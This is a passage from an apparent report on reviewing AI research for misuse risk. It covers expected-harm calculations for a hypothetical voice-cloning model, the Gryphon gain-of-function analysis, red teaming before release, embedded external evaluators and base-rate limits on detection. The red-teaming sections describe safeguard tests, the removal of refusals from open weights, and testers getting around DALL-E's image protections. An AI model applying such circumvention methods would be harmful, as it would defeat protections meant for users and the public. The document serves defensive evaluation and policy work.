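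The evidence from each stage is limited. A failed attempt at the plausibility stage may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt or tool. Good performance does not prove that anyone wants to commit the crime. Observed use comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it overrepresents attackers careless enough to get caught. Goldstein and Sastry wrote the framework for general-purpose systems, but the stages suit the voice model just as well. The lab built the model to copy voices, so it would pass the plausibility test within minutes. The lab should therefore spend its effort comparing the model with the tools already online.

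### The arithmetic of expected harm

Once an analyst has a path, the calculation is short:

Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × loss per success

Each p is the probability that the attacker passes a step, given that they have passed the earlier ones. The analyst calculates the total with and without the research. Only the difference, the marginal risk, counts against the release.

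The numbers below are invented. An attempt means that a fraudster sets out to copy a particular relative's voice. Without the lab's model, the fraudster uses existing tools that need a minute of clean speech.

| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without the model | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Extra attempts because of the model | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of finding enough speech without the model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
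| Chance of finding enough speech with the model | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that the victim believes the voice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a victim who believes it loses money | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Yearly loss without the model** | $80,000 | $2 million | $30 million |
| **Yearly loss with the model** | $88,000 | $3.3 million | $78 million |
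| **Difference** | $8,000 | $1.3 million | $48 million |

In the middle case without the model, 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 gives 400 successful frauds, which cost $2 million at $5,000 each. With the model, 11,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 gives 660 frauds, which cost $3.3 million.

The high estimate of the difference is 6,000 times the low one. That range is wider than it should be, since it's unlikely that every guess is too low at once or too high at once, but it does raise the question of which guess matters most. To find out, the lab can return to the middle case and change one input at a time:

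| Input changed | Difference at its low value | Difference at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without the model | $260,000 | $6.5 million |
| Chance of finding enough speech with the model | $420,000 | $2.4 million |
| Loss per success | $520,000 | $2.6 million |
| Chance that a victim who believes the voice loses money | $650,000 | $1.95 million |
| Extra attempts because of the model | $1 million | $1.9 million |

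The number of attempts dominates, and it is also the input that an experiment on volunteers cannot supply.

The ratio between the two totals varies much less than the difference. Releasing the model multiplies the loss by 1.1 in the low case, 1.65 in the middle case and 2.6 in the high case. The baseline number of attempts and the loss per success cancel out of the ratio, so an analyst who doesn't know how common voice fraud is can still say that the release would increase losses by about two-thirds in the middle case, though that increase is alarming only if the baseline loss is large.

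The lab can use the same arithmetic to compare its options. If it gave the weights only to speech clinics and estimated the chance of a leak at 5% a year, the expected extra fraud in the middle case would be at most about $65,000 in the first year. If another lab was going to publish an equally good model in six months, full release would start the extra fraud six months earlier, adding $650,000 in total rather than $1.3 million every year. Neither figure includes the benefit to patients, which the lab has to weigh separately.

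### What Gryphon Scientific could and could not quantify

The largest attempt to do this for a whole field of research was in biology. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the National Institutes of Health then gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to analyze the risks and benefits. The December 2015 draft was 1,001 pages long, and the final version followed in April 2016.

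Gryphon presented its method to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) in January 2016, and the board published the slides as *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016). For laboratory accidents, the analysts multiplied the probability of an infection outside containment by the probability that the outbreak escapes local control and by the consequences of a global outbreak. They interviewed laboratory workers to fill gaps in the literature. They used a range for each uncertain input rather than a single guess, and a computer drew values from the ranges many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of results without assuming that every input is low or high together.

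The published results are relative. If the chance of a laboratory infection with seasonal influenza is set at 1, the chance with pandemic influenza, which laboratories handle under stricter precautions, is 0.10, with 90% of the simulated results between 0.07 and 0.15. For the SARS virus it is 0.03. The analysts also compared modified strains with natural ones and concluded that a flu strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Many other modifications added little or no risk. A funder can use such a ranking to decide which experiments need the closest review, even without knowing how likely an accident is in any given year.

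The government had also asked for absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* why their firm could not supply it. They considered human error the main source of accidents but found only one set of error measurements taken in biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses. They write that, without absolute figures, the debate about gain-of-function research kept returning to how much risk was acceptable.

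Gryphon's analysts did not know how many deliberate attacks would be attempted, so they calculated how often someone would have to steal a virus and covertly infect a member of the public for the risk to equal that of accidents. The answer was once every 50 to 200 years. Given past incidents, they considered that frequent enough to recommend giving security as much attention as safety. The voice lab could calculate a similar threshold. In the middle case, the release adds $130 of expected loss per baseline attempt, so the added loss reaches $1 million a year at about 7,700 attempts a year. A bank's fraud team may not know the exact number of attempts, but it could probably say whether it is above or below 7,700.

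Gryphon did not quantify the risk that someone misuses published information, which is the closest parallel to the risk of publishing AI research. Its analysts asked whether a trait would help an attacker, whether a method for producing it was already in print, and which actors had the skill and motive to use it. If a method was in print, they counted no remaining risk. They therefore found little information risk left in influenza research but a significant amount in coronavirus research. At the board's meeting, one panellist objected that new work could bring new and more efficient methods. The objection also applies to AI, where many papers make a known capability cheaper or easier. Under Gryphon's rule, the voice model would carry no information risk, because other tools can already copy a voice from a minute of speech.

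Other panellists, on both sides of the debate, disputed the numbers. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own flu experiments had helped to start the controversy, considered both risks and benefits impossible to quantify, but on the same slides he estimated that safety measures like those in his field reduced the risk by a factor of more than a million. A critic of the research thought Gryphon had understated how easily SARS spreads by assuming that each patient infects 1.4 others on average, instead of about 3.

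One panellist warned that the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. In the voice example, suppose organised gangs are equally likely to ignore the model or adopt it. If they ignore it, there are 2,000 attempts and 10% of convinced victims lose money. If they adopt it, there are 50,000 attempts and 30% of convinced victims lose money, because gangs are practised at getting paid. Multiplying the averages, 26,000 and 20%, gives 5,200. Averaging the two products, 200 and 15,000, gives 7,600, which is 46% more. Analysts who treat such inputs as independent will underestimate the harm whenever the attackers who try most often are also the most skilled.

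A very long analysis is also hard for outsiders to check. Klotz had less than a month before the deadline for comments and limited his response, *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015), to the chapter on accidents. Gryphon's assessment still informed the advisory board's own evaluation of risks and benefits, according to the summary of the board's May meeting (NSABB, 2016).

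### Models, forecasts and thresholds for AI

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the same kind of calculation to AI. They built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. For each model they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts based these estimates on an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking skill. The team found that AI helped attackers in every respect, but in different ways depending on the kind of attack. This design lets analysts update the risk when a new system gets a higher score. Its weak point is the link from test scores to the behaviour of real criminals, which rests on judgement.

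Forecasters can also estimate the total directly, without modelling each step. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and practised forecasters to estimate the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI models could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA. A rise of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by at least 100,000 deaths, comes to 1,200 or more additional expected deaths a year. Nobody can check such a forecast against a record of similar epidemics, but it makes the experts' assumptions explicit, including their view that safeguards would undo most of the increase.

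Some specialists would rather spend less effort on estimating totals. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes a workshop whose participants wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a concrete trigger to a response agreed in advance. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, RAND, December 2026) sets out such a framework. It links hazardous capabilities of biological AI tools to risk thresholds, and the thresholds to policy responses, because no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in the technology.

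A lab developing a voice-cloning model might adopt an if-then rule that it will release the weights only to clinics if the model can fool a person's relatives using less than 15 seconds of that person's speech. The lab can test whether the model meets this condition without guessing how many fraudsters there are. But someone still has to set the threshold, and the sensible way to choose between 5, 15 and 30 seconds is to estimate how much fraud each would allow. With an if-then rule, the lab therefore works through the impact scenario earlier and more calmly, before it has a finished model that it wants to release.

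### Do vivid scenarios inflate probabilities?

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations within a given year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

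In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) asked specialists to think through possible futures, such as the break-up of Canada. As they considered more specific scenarios, they raised their probabilities for many of them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Choosing open-minded reviewers therefore doesn't protect a panel from this error, and may make the panel more likely to overestimate the probability of misuse when a scenario is detailed and plausible.

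Scenario writers reply that they are not making predictions. Kieslich and colleagues want plausible stories so that people can discuss what to prevent. This is a good defence of using stories to list harms. It is less convincing once people rate the stories for plausibility, as Barnett and colleagues had them do, because raters may give a high score to a story that simply reads well.

Another reply is that people also make the opposite mistake and ignore harms they have never pictured. At the advisory board's meeting on the Gryphon analysis, one panellist doubted that anyone could predict future misuse of biology from past events. If the panellist is right, reviewers who rely only on the historical record will miss new kinds of attack and underestimate the risk. A scenario raises their estimate, though perhaps by too much.

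Breaking a path into steps can help, because multiplying the probabilities shows how much each added detail lowers the overall probability. Five steps that each seem 80% likely have a joint probability of only 33%. But an analyst who multiplies along a single path will underestimate people who improvise. For example, a fraudster who finds no recording of the grandson online can call him and record his voice. Adding up the probabilities of the main alternative paths corrects for this, as long as the same fraud isn't counted twice.

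A lab can take some simple precautions against inflated numbers. It can write down an estimate of total fraud, from police or bank figures, before anyone reads a scenario. It can also have one group write the stories and another estimate the probabilities, and require the probabilities of competing outcomes to add up to 100%. If four outcomes receive 30%, 40%, 25% and 35%, the total is 130%, and dividing each by 1.3 gives about 23%, 31%, 19% and 27%. Rescaling makes the numbers consistent but not necessarily right. Where a step is easy to test, such as whether listeners believe the copied voice, a week of testing is more useful than another round of estimates.

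## How red teams examine research before release

A red team can test steps that a scenario writer has only estimated. By the 1960s, the US military used "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). AI developers now use the term for several exercises, which differ in cost and in what they can reveal.

### Three exercises that share a name

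In a paper red team, people read a proposal, a draft or a release plan and look for ways to abuse it. The review takes only an afternoon, and it can start before a model exists because the team needs only the documents.

In a capability test, testers get the artefact itself and try to do something harmful with it, or something harmless that requires the same skills.

In a safeguard test, the red team tries to get past a protection. This may be the developer's own, such as a model's refusal to copy a politician's voice, or another organisation's, such as a bank's system for recognising customers by voice. Research can unintentionally weaken other organisations' protections. Protein-design tools, for example, weakened the screening of DNA orders.

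A red team can test whether a model refuses harmful requests or what it can do once the refusals are removed, and confusing the two tests can lead to the wrong release decision. Suppose testers spend a week trying to make a voice model copy a politician, and it refuses every time. That result is reassuring if the lab plans to run the model on a website, but nearly useless if the lab plans to publish the weights, because users can then remove the refusals. In that case, the lab would need to test what the model can do without them.

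Developers don't agree on which exercises count as red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes the search for unknown risks, expert judgement and attacks on safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress tests of safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) favours a broader meaning, a critical-thinking exercise that grew out of war games, and criticises current practice for focusing on technical flaws in models. Anyone who reads that a developer "red-teamed" a model should therefore check what the testers had access to and what they were trying to do.

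### From the attacker to the release decision

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets out much of a procedure for red teaming before release. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for developers of large general-purpose models, but a university lab can use most of it. The January 2025 version is a second draft, which the institute revised after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST, its parent agency. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, shows the consultation closing in March 2025 and lists no final version.

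**The asset and the adversary.** The team first needs to know what it is protecting and from whom. The institute recommends writing a threat profile before training starts. The profile has much the same elements as the path in an impact scenario, so the voice lab can reuse its existing path, in which a small gang tries to steal an elderly person's savings.

The institute advises choosing red team members for their ability to do the task, independence from the developer and range of perspectives, and avoiding anyone whose incentives conflict with the goal. The voice lab's students know the model best, but they also want the paper published. Someone who has investigated telephone fraud would probably find more than another speech engineer. The right mix depends on the system. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour when it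 tested GPT-4, a language model, but misinformation and bias when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3.

**Access and resources.** Red teamers should have at least as much information about the system as an attacker would. If they have less time or skill than a real attacker, the institute suggests giving them extra access or an easier task to compensate. It also recommends finding the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, which helps the lab decide how to release the system. If the team can deceive relatives when it has the model's weights but not when it uses a website with registered users, the lab has a good reason to choose the website.

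The timing of tests also involves a trade-off. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early version without safeguards can reveal a model's underlying abilities, but that the findings may be obsolete by the time the product is ready. Tests of the released system reflect what users get, but come too late to stop the release. A lab with one small model can test both versions.

**The baseline.** To measure uplift, the team also has to do the task with existing tools. Suppose the voice lab recruits families who agree to receive test calls, and counts how many listeners accept a copied voice as their relative's. These results are invented:

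| Speech available to the caller | Existing tools | The lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 4 of 40 listeners (10%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| One minute | 22 of 40 (55%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The lab's model adds 45 percentage points when speech is scarce and 5 when it is plentiful. Trials that test whether AI makes novices more capable use the same kind of comparison.

The institute recommends a clearly defined task and a performance metric. A red team can't commit the crime itself, so it usually needs a substitute task, which should be at least as easy as the crime. If skilled testers fail at the substitute, the crime is probably beyond a similar attacker, but if they succeed, the crime may still be too hard. The lab's test calls are easier than real fraud because a listener who believes the voice may still refuse to send money. The 45 points are therefore evidence about only one step,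 convincing the listener, and should not go into the impact scenario as a rise in successful fraud.

The team should decide in advance when to stop, or it may stop as soon as the results suit someone. If the question is whether an attack is possible, one success is enough. To estimate a success rate, the team must fix the number of attempts and report all of them. Time limits also affect what testers look for. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while testing before release lasted six or seven months in two other cases. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. No time-limited test fully reproduces the conditions of an open-weight release, where fraudsters can keep trying for years.

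The institute's list of things to document for each exercise includes the risk, the goal, the team's expertise, its resources and access, how far it succeeded, and its own interpretation of the outcome. Including the team's interpretation makes it harder for a developer to present a near miss as a clean result. A detailed report can be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The voice lab could give the full version to whoever decides on the release, and publish the numbers but leave out the methods that worked best.

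An if-then rule is also useful for the release decision. Before the test, the lab might decide to give the weights only to speech clinics if the model's lead at ten seconds exceeds 20 points. It would also help if someone outside the project made the decision. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to enforce it.

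### A paper red team on the voice-copying project

Before it recruits any families, the lab can spend an afternoon attacking its own plans. It might invite a bank's fraud investigator, a speech therapist, an engineer from another group and a student who has not worked on the project. They read the draft paper, the completed checklist, the impact scenario and the plan to give the weights to clinics. Each of them then takes an attacker's part, while the lead researcher answers factual questions but does not defend the project. They might raise these objections:

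| Objection | What the lab had assumed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A voicemail greeting can supply ten seconds of speech | Attackers depend on recordings posted online | Raise the estimated chance of finding enough speech |
| A fraudster could apply for the weights as a clinic | The main danger is a leak from a genuine clinic | Check applicants against an official register |
| A victim can't hear an inaudible watermark | The watermark protects victims | Count it only as help for banks and investigators |
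| An appendix reveals the training step that the paper leaves out | Redaction would slow down imitators | Rewrite the appendix or choose another option |
| Some banks recognise customers by voice | The victim is always a relative | Ask a bank to test its system before release |

The first objection changes the impact scenario's estimates. In the middle case, the chance of finding enough speech for the model was 60%. If voicemail raises it to 75%, 11,000 attempts lead to 825 successful frauds instead of 660. The yearly loss with the model becomes about $4.1 million, and the loss added by the release rises from $1.3 million to $2.1 million. Voicemail doesn't help attackers who use existing tools, because a greeting is far shorter than the minute of speech those tools need.

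None of the questions on the checklist would have led the lab to the appendix. The scenario included a chance that the weights would leak, but the lab had chosen the probability itself. The paper red team attacks the precautions as well as the model. It is particularly useful for plans such as redaction and restricted access, which the lab can still change easily.

The weakness of reviewing research by discussion is that nobody tests the attacks. The investigator may be wrong about voicemail, perhaps because the greetings are too noisy to copy a voice from, and the group will miss attacks that none of its members can imagine. The lab can use the group's objections to choose what to test. Here the obvious choices are voice copies made from voicemail greetings and, with a bank's permission, the bank's voice-recognition system.

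### Tests of open-weight and biological models

Developers who plan to release a model's weights need to test what a determined user could turn the model into. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, its researchers retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. After the review, which took several weeks, OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The assessors could find weaknesses in the experiments, but they had to rely on the company to run them.

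For general-purpose models that can help with biology, developers have relied heavily on expert judgement. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that answered every request, even harmful ones. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They can tell when an answer is wrong, but they have to imagine how a novice would use a correct one. OpenAI also let outside groups test biosafety and cybersecurity on models with and without safety measures, so that they could distinguish what a model could do from what its safeguards prevented.

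A specialised biological model may have no refusals to test. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. They then checked that the model performed poorly on such viruses, whereas capability tests usually look for good performance. As with gpt-oss, whose weights are also open, it is harder to determine whether a user could restore the missing ability by further training.

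### Independence and the right to publish

An outside red team is useful to the public only if it can report what it finds. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, even if they found a serious problem. The company's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

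In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce. These assessments mostly concern how models behave and how companies develop them, but a red team looking for misuse would need similar rights.

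Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's side of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms of Apollo's agreement.

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
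|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to an employee's | Certain sensitive information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

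Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's complete findings, including those the public can't see, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

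An evaluator's right to describe a redaction is valuable, but it doesn't replace the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full text but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can be fairly sure that Anthropic didn't write the conclusions, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

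Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too socially close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. Funding raises a related problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

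At OpenAI, the complaint is more about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

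The timing of access matters as well as its breadth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing it and using it internally. Late testing is less of a problem for misuse by outsiders, who usually get the model only on release, but it still leaves the developer little time to act on a bad result.

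### The charge that red teaming is for show

Feffer and colleagues examined six published red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what counts as success. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Developers published specific examples of harmful output in only three cases, and often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

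Of the 104 papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information or help with phishing. This imbalance matters for misuse review because a team can list many offensive outputs without testing whether the model would help a criminal.

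No release was blocked in these cases, but the cases came from public reports and news stories, mostly about models that companies had released or were about to release. They could leave out a model that a company shelved after testing and never announced. Red teaming can also be useful without stopping a release. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found a way around DALL-E's protections against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened those protections before launch. Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to vague exercises and exaggerated claims, but they want developers to keep red teaming alongside other tests.

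Microsoft's red team responded to such scepticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The paper recommends imitating real attacks on complete systems rather than testing only the model inside them. This is a better answer to the complaint that red teaming has no method than to the complaint that it is for show, because the team was testing its own employer's products.

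Feffer and colleagues proposed a set of questions for developers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise, including which risks they are testing for, what resources the team has and who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds. The US draft guidance covers many of the same topics. For outside evaluators, Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These documents make it easier to compare exercises and notice what a developer has left out.

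In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what evaluators working inside companies should see or how they should report it. OpenAI told NPR in November that there were still none for these embedded evaluations. For now, each evaluator has to negotiate its terms with the company it is examining.

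## What probability and incentives imply about detecting rare misuse

Some limits of misuse review follow from probability and incentives alone, so even a carefully designed checklist or a skilled red team would face them. Several arise because truly concerning research is probably rare.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an AI conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 10 are concerning, and uses a checklist with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The checklist flags 8 of the 10 concerning papers. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is therefore only 8 out of about 508, or 1.6%.

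A flag is informative, since the checklist is 16 times as likely to flag a concerning paper as a harmless one. But harmless papers outnumber concerning ones by 999 to 1, so most flagged papers are harmless. For half of the flags to be right, the checklist could flag only 8 harmless papers, which would require a specificity of 99.92%. Broad questions about whether anyone could use a result for harm are unlikely to achieve a specificity near that level.

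Doctors face the same problem with screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Doctors often give the sensitivity instead of this figure. A committee that knows its checklist catches 80% of dangerous papers could similarly assume that a flagged paper is probably dangerous.

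The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI research. With the same checklist, it would be 14% at a base rate of 1% and 64% at a base rate of 10%. A funder of pathogen research can therefore take a flag more seriously than a general machine-learning conference can.

### What a second stage changes

The usual remedy is to follow a quick, broad check with a stricter one. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, recommend this for biology, with a first sort that most projects would pass easily. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a similar approach to HIV testing, in which a highly specific test confirms the positives from a highly sensitive one.

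Suppose ethics reviewers read the 508 flagged papers, and that their own sensitivity is 75% and their specificity 98%:

| | Concerning papers flagged | Harmless papers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Concerning papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Checklist, then reviewers | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

The second stage removes 98% of the false alarms but doubles the share of concerning papers missed, from 20% to 40%, because the two stages' sensitivities multiply (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If each paper takes two hours to read, reviewers spend about 170 hours for every concerning paper they find.

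They also never see the two papers that the checklist missed, which someone would have to find among nearly 9,500 unflagged papers. The new US policy allows audits of up to a quarter of researchers' declarations. An audit of the same share of the unflagged papers would have a 44% chance of including at least one of the two, and the auditors would still have to recognise it.

These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the checklist's. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends using a different kind of test where one exists. Reviewers who read only the authors' answers will tend to repeat the checklist's false alarms. If they clear 80% of the harmless papers instead of 98%, 100 false alarms remain. Even if they flag all 8 concerning papers, only 7% of their flags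 are correct. A fraud investigator or a short test of the model would provide more independent evidence.

### What a clean record proves

Institutions sometimes defend light review by saying that nothing has gone wrong. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) cites the director of a US institute that distributed much of the country's biodefence funding. The director reportedly said that the National Institutes of Health had not, in recent decades, looked back on any research it funded and judged the funding or publication improper.

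If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". An event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never occurring in *n* cases. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. If a conference has published 3,000 papers without any misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate is still about 1 in 1,000.

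The rule also applies to tests of the tools themselves. A checklist that flags all 10 dangerous papers in a trial could still miss up to 26% of such papers. If a red team fails in all 60 of its attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 5% per attempt. At that rate, a fraudster who tried 100 times would almost certainly get through at least once.

All this assumes that someone would notice the misuse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which is about medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If only one case of misuse in ten is detected, the bound for the 3,000 papers rises from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody can trace a fraudulent call to a particular voice model, the absence of reported cases sets no useful limit. Recent papers also provide weaker evidence than old ones, because criminals have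 had less time to use them.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous result may get out when several groups have it, even if each group judges its own results fairly well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. Suppose five labs each discover how to copy a voice from ten seconds of speech, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each lab means well but has a 20% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If the labs judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%.

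If *N* groups each err independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For ten labs that each have a 20% chance of error, this is 89%. To keep the overall chance at 20% with five labs, each lab would have to reduce its own chance of error to 4.4%. The most optimistic lab decides for all of them, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

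The formula requires the labs' errors to be independent, which is unlikely if they read the same literature and ask the same experts. If all five always reached the same verdict, the risk would stay at 20%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the risk would be 44%. The formula also treats one publication as enough to do all the damage, which is more accurate for a model's weights than for a hint in a conference talk.

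Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it:

- **Deliberation.** The labs share their evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, the labs may not know about one another, and sharing the details may itself spread the hazard.
- **Adjusting one's own estimate.** Each lab assumes that it is the most optimistic of the group, and asks what it would then believe. It needs no contact with the others, but it does need a rough idea of how many there are.
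- **Deference.** A lab keeps its opinion but follows existing rules or a majority vote, or at least imagines how such a vote would go. With five independent labs, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is about 6%.

Biologists used the last approach in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. A recent case is similar in some ways. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Laboratories in other countries that find the same weaknesses have no such arrangement.

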